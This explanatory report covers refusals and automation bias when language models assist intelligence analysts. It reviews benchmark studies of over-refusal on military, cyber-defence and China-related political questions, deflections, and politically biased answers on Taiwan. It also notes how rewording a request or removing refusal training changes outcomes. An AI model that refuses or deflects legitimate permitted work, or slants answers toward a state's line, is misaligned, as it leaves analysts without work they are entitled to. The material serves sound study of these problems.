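# Refusals and automation bias when language models assist geopolitical intelligence analysis

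## How analysts work, why models refuse, and what automation bias is

Geopolitical intelligence analysts judge what foreign governments, armies and armed groups are doing and what they are likely to do next. For example, a senior defence official might ask whether a foreign army that has moved several brigades to its neighbour's border is holding an exercise or preparing to attack. Analysts now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to search and summarise reports, draft text and check conclusions for flaws. A model may refuse to answer, or give too little detail to be useful, because the topic looks dangerous. It may also give a wrong answer that the analyst accepts.

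### From question to finished judgment

The official's question goes to an all-source analyst, who works from every kind of reporting rather than a single kind such as satellite images, and who rarely collects any of it. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, an essay written under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over the gathering of information, and then its interpretation, to a service that can go where they cannot. Case officers recruit people with access to foreign deliberations, and other officers photograph missile sites from space or intercept communications. The all-source analyst interprets what these officers collect.

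The file on the border question might hold satellite images of tanks and a field hospital, an intercepted order cancelling leave, a recruited source's account of a staff meeting, and a press release announcing an exercise. The analyst asks how far to trust each item. The ministry that issued the press release has a motive to deceive, and the source may have heard about the meeting secondhand. The analyst then considers possible explanations for the build-up. The obvious ones are an exercise and an attack, but it could also be a bluff meant to win a concession.

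Many analysts use a structured analytic technique at this point, which is a set procedure meant to make their reasoning explicit and reduce bias. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst draws a grid with the explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, scores each item against every explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Tanks at the border fit an exercise, an attack and a bluff equally well, so they barely help the analyst choose between them. Fresh blood supplies in the field hospital are more useful because they fit an attack but count against an exercise.

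The written judgment uses a fixed vocabulary for probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for all US intelligence agencies, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 5 to 20 percent and "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent, so an analyst who writes that an attack this month is unlikely has committed to that second range. The analyst states confidence in the basis for the judgment in a separate sentence. Where appropriate, the analyst also names indicators, which are events that would change the judgment if they occurred, such as the arrival of bridging equipment.

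A language model could help at almost any of these points, and the CIA already has a chat-style tool for open sources. But the work breaks down into smaller questions, some of which sound bad out of context because an officer planning an attack would ask them too. For example, an analyst may need to know how much ammunition a week-long offensive would need, or which bridges the attacker would have to take first.

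### Where ICD 203 came from and what it requires

The rules on likelihood and confidence come from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. In a 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies, analysts concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no such stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the directive from that estimate through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make a person or office responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. ODNI issued the directive in 2007 and replaced it with the present text in January 2015.

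The text sets five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, which includes awareness of one's own assumptions and attention to contrary information. It must be independent of political considerations, arrive in time to be of use, and draw on all available sources. The remaining requirement is that it meet nine analytic tradecraft standards, which ask analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, including possible deception;
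2. express how likely an event is and how confident they are, and explain the causes of the uncertainty;
3. keep reported information apart from their own assumptions and judgments;
4. assess plausible alternative explanations;
5. address what matters to the reader and what follows from the analysis;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front;
7. explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier products;
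8. make the most accurate judgment possible, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong;
9. use visual material where it helps.

Several of these apply directly to work with a language model, though whether model output can satisfy them is a separate question. The eighth is in tension with safety training, since a model that declines hard questions about weapons leaves the kind of gap that ODNI tells analysts to avoid. Under the objectivity requirement, analysts must also be alert to the influence of existing positions. In 2015 ODNI presumably had earlier human judgments in mind, but a fluent first draft written by a model can influence analysts in the same way.

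ODNI made technical amendments to ICD 203 in December 2022, on the role of the ombuds who handles complaints about analysis, and in June 2023, when it added annual training. There is no public sign of a revision in 2025 or 2026. FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes 2025 amendments to two workplace directives but none to ICD 203. This is weak evidence that ICD 203 wasn't revised, because the list also omits its 2022 and 2023 amendments.

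Better evidence comes from how ODNI dealt with AI, for which it wrote a separate directive, ICD 505, in January 2025. That directive, *Artificial Intelligence*, refers questions of analytic bias back to ICD 203, holds staff responsible for analysis they derive from AI, and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace AI findings. The Cipher Brief's *Case for analytic tradecraft reform*, a later opinion piece, treats ICD 203's nine standards as current and argues that ODNI should extend them to cover the data that goes into AI tools, the prompts analysts write and the reasons for choosing a model.

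### How safety training produces refusals

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on example conversations, and for safety they pair harmful requests with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum, which in simplified form is:

L = α · L(refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) · L(answering harmless requests)

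Each L is a measure of error that training reduces. When α is 1, the model is trained only on harmful requests and refusals. Lower values of α give more weight to ordinary questions with ordinary answers.

A harmful request consists mostly of harmless words. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part from training examples of harmful requests. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 stripped of its original safeguards refused 3.6 percent of the cleaned requests. After training with α at 1, it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, which gives four-fifths of the weight to harmless examples, it still refused 71 percent. The rate fell as the researchers reworded the requests further from the originals, reaching 45 percent for the loosest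 paraphrases.

These were small, older open models, and the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, and another experiment supports it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked how similarly a model treated 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only looked toxic and 25 ordinary ones during safety training. The similarity between the toxic prompts and the lookalikes stayed high throughout, so training the model to refuse the toxic ones also made it refuse more of the lookalikes.

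The choice of harmless training examples strongly affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples with 248 that closely resembled the harmful ones. On a test set of harmless but alarming prompts, the Llama 3 model's refusal rate fell from nearly 100 percent to 59 percent. However, on one set of harmful requests, the share that got past the model rose from 1.4 to 8 percent. By the same logic, a developer whose training data contains few legitimate military questions should expect the model to refuse many of them.

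Military and intelligence work is full of such questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) point out that military action is inherently violent and that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has a commercial interest in objecting to refusals, but the point hardly depends on who makes it. An analyst and a recruit to a terrorist group would ask how the group hides roadside bombs in nearly the same words, and the model usually can't check who is asking.

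Small changes of wording can therefore determine whether a model answers or refuses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the request opened by asking how to light the material at a distance.

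OpenAI responded by changing what it rewards. Under "safe-completion" training, which it introduced with GPT-5, each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. For example, a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety earns 0.18, while a general overview that scores 0.5 and 1.0 earns 0.5, so training favours the overview. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, Yuan and colleagues found that this training made models more helpful and, on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, safer. The gain is less clear for analysts, who often already have the overview and may be asking for the detail it leaves out.

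### Four ways to get no answer

FitzGerald and colleagues sort unanswered questions by why they went unanswered, and their categories are useful well beyond their own test. The examples below are invented replies to the question about which bridges an attacker would need first.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model says it will not answer, for reasons of safety or policy | "I can't help with planning an attack." |
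| Deflection | The model does not openly refuse, but stays generic or changes the subject | A paragraph on why rivers matter in war, with no bridge named |
| Abstention | The model declines because it lacks the knowledge | "I have no information on bridges in that sector." |
| Runtime filter | Software outside the model blocks the prompt or the reply | A blank response |

Analysts should sometimes welcome an abstention. One of FitzGerald and colleagues' machine-generated test questions concerned the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic-warfare equipment, without naming a carrier. Nobody could answer that, so an abstention that says so alerts the analyst to a real gap in the question, whereas a refusal on safety grounds provides no information about the evidence.

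Deflection is harder to notice, and safe-completion training makes it harder to define. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5 openly declined to give the technical details and then offered general guidance, so the user could see what was missing. The same guidance without the open refusal would count as a deflection.

Runtime filters matter separately because a system's operator can change or remove them far more easily than trained behaviour. Many are classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes as smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests or replies during a conversation. A filter can be deliberately broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, knowing that this would affect many legitimate users. A user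 whose question is blocked may therefore still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

It can also be hard to tell a filter's block from a model's refusal afterward. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both return the same "refusal" code, and a separate field identifies the classifier responsible. Anyone who counts only the code will mix the two.

### Automation bias and how to count it

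Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The term comes from 1990s research on pilots in automated cockpits. The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is adopting or acting on wrong machine advice. For example, the model misreads a date and reports that an exercise ended last week, and the analyst copies this into the draft. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. If the model summarises two hundred reports and leaves out the one about blood supplies, an analyst who reads only the summary will miss it.

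People also err in the other direction, by rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. This is called algorithm aversion. An analyst who has caught a model in one mistake may dismiss a later warning that is sound. Agencies want calibrated reliance, in which analysts match their trust to the model's accuracy, following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That is difficult with language models because their performance is so uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well on some hard tasks and fail on others that look simpler. A good answer on missile ranges is therefore weak evidence that the model's next answer, on troop numbers, will be good.

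Measuring reliance takes two rates:

- the share of wrong advice followed: of all the cases in which the machine was wrong, the fraction in which the person went along with it;
- the share of correct advice rejected: of all the cases in which the machine was right, the fraction in which the person decided otherwise.

An analyst with calibrated reliance rarely follows wrong advice and rarely rejects correct advice. Accuracy alone can hide differences in how often analysts make these two errors. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One analyst accepts every answer, so she follows all of the wrong advice, rejects none of the correct advice, and scores 80. Her colleague accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers (60 percent) and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones (10 percent). He also scores 80, because he keeps 72 correct answers and reverses 8 wrong ones. An agency that looked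 only at scores could not distinguish the analyst who never checks from the one who checks but is mistaken half the time when he overturns an answer.

Following a high share of wrong advice does not by itself prove automation bias, because some people would have made the same mistakes alone. Experimenters can account for this by recording each person's answer before the advice appears, or by giving a comparison group no advice. Omission errors need a different design, because both rates count only cases in which the machine gave advice. To find these errors, a researcher has to know what the machine left out and check whether the analyst found it anyway.

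## Benchmark tests of refusals on military and conflict questions

To measure refusals, researchers put a fixed list of questions to many models and count how often each model refuses. Two such tests on military topics gave nearly opposite results for GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. FitzGerald and colleagues found that it refused 95 percent of a list of soldiers' questions, while Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found that it refused none of 519 questions about military law. The two teams chose very different questions, which probably explains most of the gap. No single refusal rate applies to intelligence work, because an analyst may ask both kinds of question.

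### The EdgeRunner test

FitzGerald and colleagues used three sets of questions. US Army veterans wrote the first 221 without help from AI, with a 20-year Special Forces veteran as the main author. They were asked to write questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. Three open models then wrote variations on these questions and rated the results, and the researchers kept the best 1,500. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote a separate set of 1,047 questions in 62 categories, including intelligence analysis, signals intelligence and nuclear strategy.

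The researchers tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on all three sets. Software searched each reply for words that often accompany a refusal, such as "I can't". If it found any, a second model judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection, an abstention or an answer. Replies without these words counted as answers, except blank ones, which had their own category. The researchers also tried using the judge model alone, but its safety training often led it to mark full answers as refusals because their content was violent.

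These are the results for some of the models on the veterans' 221 questions, in percent. The rows leave out abstentions, which never reached 1 percent.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
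| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 97.3 |

Refusal rates often depended more on the developer than on the size of the model. All six OpenAI models in the test refused at least 87 percent of the questions, while all six Google models, from a very small one to Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused between 49 and 60 percent. With 221 questions, chance could move a rate of 40 percent by about six points either way, so the test can't rank models with similar rates, such as Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash.

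Some models also left questions unanswered without openly refusing. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45 percent of the questions and left 61 percent unanswered in total, with deflections making up most of the difference. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for one question in eight. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blanks to runtime filters.

Settings also affected how often a model answered. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58 percent of the questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 17 percent with it on. An agency that tested the model in one setting and used it in the other would badly misjudge how often it refuses.

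### How much weight the EdgeRunner figures can bear

The veterans chose questions that they expected models to refuse, so GPT-5.2's 95 percent refusal rate does not measure how often it would refuse a soldier's everyday questions, let alone an analyst's. Refusal rates are far lower on ordinary material. GPT-4.1 refused 87 percent of the veterans' questions, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tracked refusals from July to September 2025 on content drawn from Wikipedia articles, put its rate at 3.9 percent.

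Even modest changes to the questions affected how often the models answered. On the 1,500 machine-written variations, GPT-5.2 answered 16 percent instead of 4 percent, and Claude 4.5 Opus answered 54 percent instead of 39 percent. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on both sets of questions, with a correlation above 0.9. The test is therefore more reliable for comparing models' refusal rates than for estimating how often any of them would refuse in practice.

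The 1,047 questions generated by gpt-oss-120b deserve much less weight. FitzGerald and colleagues describe them as legitimate queries, but their instructions to the model asked for requests that an aligned assistant "should *refuse*", for example because they seek classified details. The researchers then filtered out requests for illegal activities, and they concede that many of the remaining questions are unrealistic. A model that declines one of these questions may be behaving correctly. EdgeRunner AI shares only this set with outside researchers, so they can't check whether the veterans' questions are as routine as the company believes.

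The scoring probably overstates the answer rates somewhat. A reply goes to the judge model only if it contains a word from a list. The list is long and broad, and includes "safe", "never" and "content", so it should catch most evasive replies. But a bland paragraph on why rivers matter in war might contain none of the words and would then count as an answer. The scoring also ignores whether an answer is correct. Three different judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6 percent of the time, which suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but all three could share the same mistakes. A full comparison with human ratings was left for later.

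The company's commercial interest also matters here, because FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that armed forces need models trained without refusals from an early stage. But they also reported that their own EdgeRunner 20B, adapted from an OpenAI model, refused 97 percent of the veterans' questions. When they altered that model to remove its refusals, it answered far more questions but did somewhat worse on other military tasks, and its performance on those tasks fell further as they removed more refusals.

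Finally, the newest models in the test, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025, and their developers have since released several successors. The researchers also used ordinary commercial versions, whereas some governments can obtain models built to refuse less. The percentages are best read as showing how commercial models behaved at the start of 2026 on questions chosen to be difficult for them.

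### Why questions on military law drew almost no refusals

Johns and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, studied whether models follow the rules that bind US forces. They used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to write multiple-choice questions from clauses in the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, Marine Corps training material on the rules of engagement, and the military's ethics regulation. One question is about what limits a strike likely to cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the attacker must take feasible precautions.

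Of the 21 models tested, Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, declining 9 of the 519 questions (1.7 percent). DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 percent and Claude 4.5 Haiku 1.1 percent. Most of the models refused no questions. These figures may overstate refusals, because Johns and colleagues counted every reply that did not amount to A, B or C as a refusal.

Differences between the models can't explain the gap with the EdgeRunner results. GPT-5 Mini was in both tests, and it refused 95 percent of the veterans' questions but none of the questions on military law. DeepSeek R1 answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, yet it was among the models that refused most often on military law.

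The questions differ in several ways that would each reduce refusals in Johns and colleagues' test. Johns and colleagues asked about rules that restrain force, while many of the veterans' questions presumably concerned how to use force or survive it. Their questions were also multiple-choice, and a model that picks option B reveals nothing an attacker could use, whereas a full answer about explosives might. They also reviewed their questions by hand to avoid violence, because they didn't want alarming words to set off safety filters, and this removed much of what EdgeRunner AI had set out to measure. Neither team asked the same questions in both forms, so the size of each effect is unknown.

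Analysts ask both kinds of question. They might ask whether a neighbour's strike on a fuel depot was lawful, which is similar to the questions on military law, and a model will very likely answer. They might also ask how much ammunition the neighbour needs for a week-long offensive, which is closer to the questions on the veterans' list.

Johns and colleagues also looked at which questions caused the few refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when troops may fire, perhaps because of words such as "engage". Qwen refused some questions on the law of neutrality, which the researchers attributed to political sensitivity. Both explanations are plausible, but each rests on a handful of replies.

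Wrong answers were much more common than refusals in this test. Average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 percent. Even Qwen, which refused most often, gave a wrong answer about nine times as often as it refused. On questions like these, accepting a confident wrong answer is a greater risk for an analyst than getting no reply.

### Requests from a cyber-defence contest

Both military tests used questions written for a benchmark. The requests in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) were closer to real work. Students typed all 2,390 of them during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The students wanted help, and nobody selected their requests for being likely to fail. Cyber defence also resembles intelligence analysis in that people have to study an attacker's methods to counter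 them.

The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. The models refused 44 percent of requests for help securing a system's settings and 34 percent of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the rest.

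All of these rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for set phrases, and they counted merely vague replies as refusals. When they read 200 replies, they judged 35 percent to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50 percent.

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused students' requests more often when the students explained that they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the defending team. The models refused 21.8 percent of these requests and 11.6 percent of the others. The researchers suggest that attackers often claim to be security researchers, so models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

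Another possible explanation is that students mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something that sounded bad. To test this, the researchers rewrote refused requests without the statement of permission, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a model may answer a refused request on a second try anyway, and the researchers do not report trying the original wording again. At least one rewrite also changed more than the statement of permission, turning a tool "to train our cyber athletes" into one to "enhance our skills".

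The samples are also small. The published rates imply that only about 130 to 140 of the 2,390 requests mentioned permission. Campbell and colleagues highlight a 50 percent refusal rate for requests that combined a statement of permission with attack vocabulary, but by the same calculation there were only about ten such requests.

It is uncertain whether stating one's authority makes refusals more likely, but these data show no sign that it helps. An analyst who begins a question by describing an official role therefore can't count on better treatment.

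### When refusing is correct

A low refusal rate is sometimes a bad result. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts that violate international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and prisoners in war. They based the prompts on 161 rules collected by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One is a question about how to disguise fighters as civilians. Eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 refused between 88.8 percent (Mistral Large) and 100 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the prompts.

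Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved its perfect score partly by refusing too much, since it answered only 66 percent of harmless prompts. Mavi and colleagues then gave it a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, describing what the law forbids and requires. With this prompt, it answered 94 percent of harmless prompts and still refused at least 98 percent of unlawful ones. Operators can evidently reduce needless refusals in some models without retraining them or giving up much safety. However, this result comes from one older model and from prompts whose unlawful purpose was obvious.

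"Refusal" also has a broader meaning in this study than in the EdgeRunner test. When asked whether captors may flog prisoners as a deterrent, Gemini 2.0 Flash explained that international law prohibits it and discussed the evidence on deterrence. Mavi and colleagues present this as a refusal because the model didn't endorse the idea. FitzGerald and colleagues, like most analysts, would presumably call it an answer. This difference alone means the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

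The unlawful prompts are also written as if by the person committing the crime, who asks how "we" can do something. An analyst would ask how an armed group disguises its fighters and how to recognise them. The study does not show how often a model would mistake the analyst's question for the criminal's.

### Political topics and Chinese models

Models also refuse questions that involve no weapons or violence. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a summary by the European think tank CEIAS, gives the refusal rates as 30 to 60 percent for Chinese models and 0 to 3 percent for Western ones. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which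 suggests that the Chinese models are not just more cautious about everything.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested how the setting of a request affects refusals. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and set otherwise identical versions in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in the invented place. For example, Kimi K2.6 planned a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

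US models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in other countries. Analysts working on China may therefore get more refusals than colleagues working on France, even with a US model.

But nationality alone is a poor predictor. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics in general, by comparing requests for political harm with non-political requests of similar severity. The gap in strictness between Chinese and other models was 18 percentage points wider on the political requests, but with only eight models this difference was not statistically significant, and it vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence that Chinese models are strict about China is much stronger.

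Models may refuse less often when the user wants to understand political activity rather than take part in it. Liu and colleagues gave the Chinese models the same material again, in Chinese, and asked them only to classify how far each request could mobilise people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi completed all 432 classifications. Doubao refused 62, all of them involving requests to organise people in China. Classifying a text is much closer to an analyst's job than organising a petition, so the 86 percent figure probably overstates the trouble an analyst would have. But classification requires little more than a label, much like the multiple-choice questions on military law, and the models might refuse more often if asked for a full assessment of unrest in a Chinese province.

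Deflections made up 2 percent of the Chinese models' replies to political requests in English and 23 percent in Chinese. In the Chinese deflections, the models recommended official channels or hedged so much that they gave little help. A test that counted only open refusals would have missed these replies and made the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

More recent models show the same sensitivity, at least when asked to write rather than explain. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models in July 2026 to write social media posts based on claims. It mainly tested which models would spread state propaganda, but it also included two control tests of 50 claims each. One used uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other used well-documented claims that the Chinese government dislikes, such as that its army violently suppressed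 the Tiananmen Square protests. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed the claim on without weakening it.

| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 |

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, treated the two kinds of claim almost alike. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to write the posts critical of China than the harmless ones. Quelle and colleagues attribute its low score on harmless facts to general caution about political posts. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 18 points suggests that some of the decline in other models is ordinary hedging on disputed subjects, but hedging can hardly explain a fall from 96 to 18.

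Part of the drop for Kimi K3 came from a runtime filter. Moonshot, the model's developer, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could reply. Agencies that run a downloaded copy on their own computers would avoid that filter, but not any restrictions Moonshot had trained into the model.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Claude and GPT models refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of these "refusals" were abstentions in which the model said it did not know the person, so the study doesn't cleanly separate censorship from ignorance.

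On Taiwan, one-sided answers may be a more common problem than refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of models with ten questions about the island's sovereignty, in Chinese and English. All six Chinese models failed. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none of the questions in either language, and R1's written reasoning included a reminder that it must convey the One China principle. In at least one case, the server returned an error instead of a reply to questions as basic as "Is Taiwan a country?" But many of the failures were fluent replies that presented Beijing's position as fact. Yet DeepSeek R1 answered more of the EdgeRunner veterans' questions than any other public model, so a buyer who looked only at refusal rates might well have chosen it.

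The bias can also depend on details that an analyst would not think to check, such as whether a text uses Traditional Chinese characters, as in Taiwan, or Simplified ones, as in mainland China. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 passed all ten questions of a Taiwan test in Traditional characters but only one of the same ten in Simplified. The test is short, but the drop is too large to be chance. An analyst who tried the model in Traditional characters and found it balanced could then paste in a mainland document and get Beijing's view, and no refusal would alert them to the change.

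## Company policies, government contracts and deployed systems

Most of the models in these tests were publicly available versions. A government analyst may have a different version under different terms, and benchmarks can't show which limits apply to her. Contracts, court records and company statements can show some of these limits. They rarely give a refusal rate, but they often reveal who set a limit, what it covers and who could lift it.

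Which version of a model an agency uses can matter a good deal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using Anthropic's commercial Claude model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, also describes in unusual detail the limits on a model built for government. Much of that description rests on declarations by Anthropic's staff, but the government was the opposing party and did not dispute it, so it is better evidence than a press release.

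### Contracts, training and filters

A model's training, a runtime filter or the contract may limit what an analyst can get from the model. The contract, which includes the developer's usage policy, sets out what customers may use the model for. These limits can differ. For example, a contract might allow an analyst to ask which bridges an attacking army would have to take first, but the model might refuse because of its training.

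Anthropic builds a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. On commercial Claude, Anthropic's filters can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the filtering software only records a risk score for each prompt and can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If Claude Gov declines a question, the cause is therefore almost certainly its training, unless the agency or a contractor has added its own filter.

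The court describes the usage policy for the Pentagon as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic can't see what Pentagon staff ask Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms, so Claude could fully answer a question that breaks the contract.

The terms also depend on who sells the model. OpenAI's policy barred military use in 2023, but the Pentagon could already access OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and applied different policies. This account comes from OpenAI employees' statements in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

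### What the policies allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy from October 2025, prohibit ordinary ChatGPT users from using it for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". They also prohibit attempts to compromise people's privacy, including by monitoring or profiling them. An analyst who used a personal account to profile a foreign general might break both rules, even if the model answered every question.

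Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* describes Anthropic's public policy on surveillance as broader than OpenAI's, with fewer exceptions. OpenAI restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow legal monitoring. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* notes that OpenAI and its competitors ban the public from using their models to develop weapons of mass destruction.

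Anthropic makes exceptions for some government customers. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, the company said that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns and giving advance warning of possible military activity. Assessing whether brigades at a border are preparing to attack clearly falls under the second example. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two remaining bans were on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

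OpenAI reached its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which permits "all lawful purposes" with some conditions. The Pentagon may not use the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or its own policy requires human control, or deliberately use it for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted a weapons ban that did not depend on law or policy. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later government could not loosen the weapons condition by changing them.

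Many intelligence analysts fall outside that agreement. OpenAI added in March that the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement. The CIA isn't part of the Pentagon, so the existing agreement presumably doesn't cover it either.

In February 2025, Google removed from its *AI Principles* a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The principles cover what Google builds, so they don't help much in predicting which questions its Gemini models will answer for an analyst. Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes. The Intercept lists logistics and intelligence decision-making among the intended uses.

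OpenAI and Anthropic rely on different kinds of limit, as the table shows for early 2026.

| Limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI on classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | General usage policy | Allows foreign intelligence analysis; bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Allows all lawful purposes, with conditions on surveillance and weapons |
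| Training | Standard safety training | Refuses less with classified material, according to Anthropic | Safety-trained, according to OpenAI |
| Runtime filter | Can intervene | Records risk scores but can't intervene | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers |

OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards, runs the models only in the cloud, and won't supply versions with "guardrails off". It criticises other labs for reducing their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies. The court's description of Claude Gov partly fits that criticism, because Anthropic could not technically enforce its two bans.

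An analyst might therefore get fewer answers from OpenAI's system, even though its contract permits more uses. Permission to use a model for all lawful purposes doesn't require the model to answer every lawful question. How often this happens is unknown, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether its classifiers block requests or only report them.

### What "refuse less" means for Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 and said that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It gave no refusal rate for Claude Gov or for its commercial models, so the difference could be large or small.

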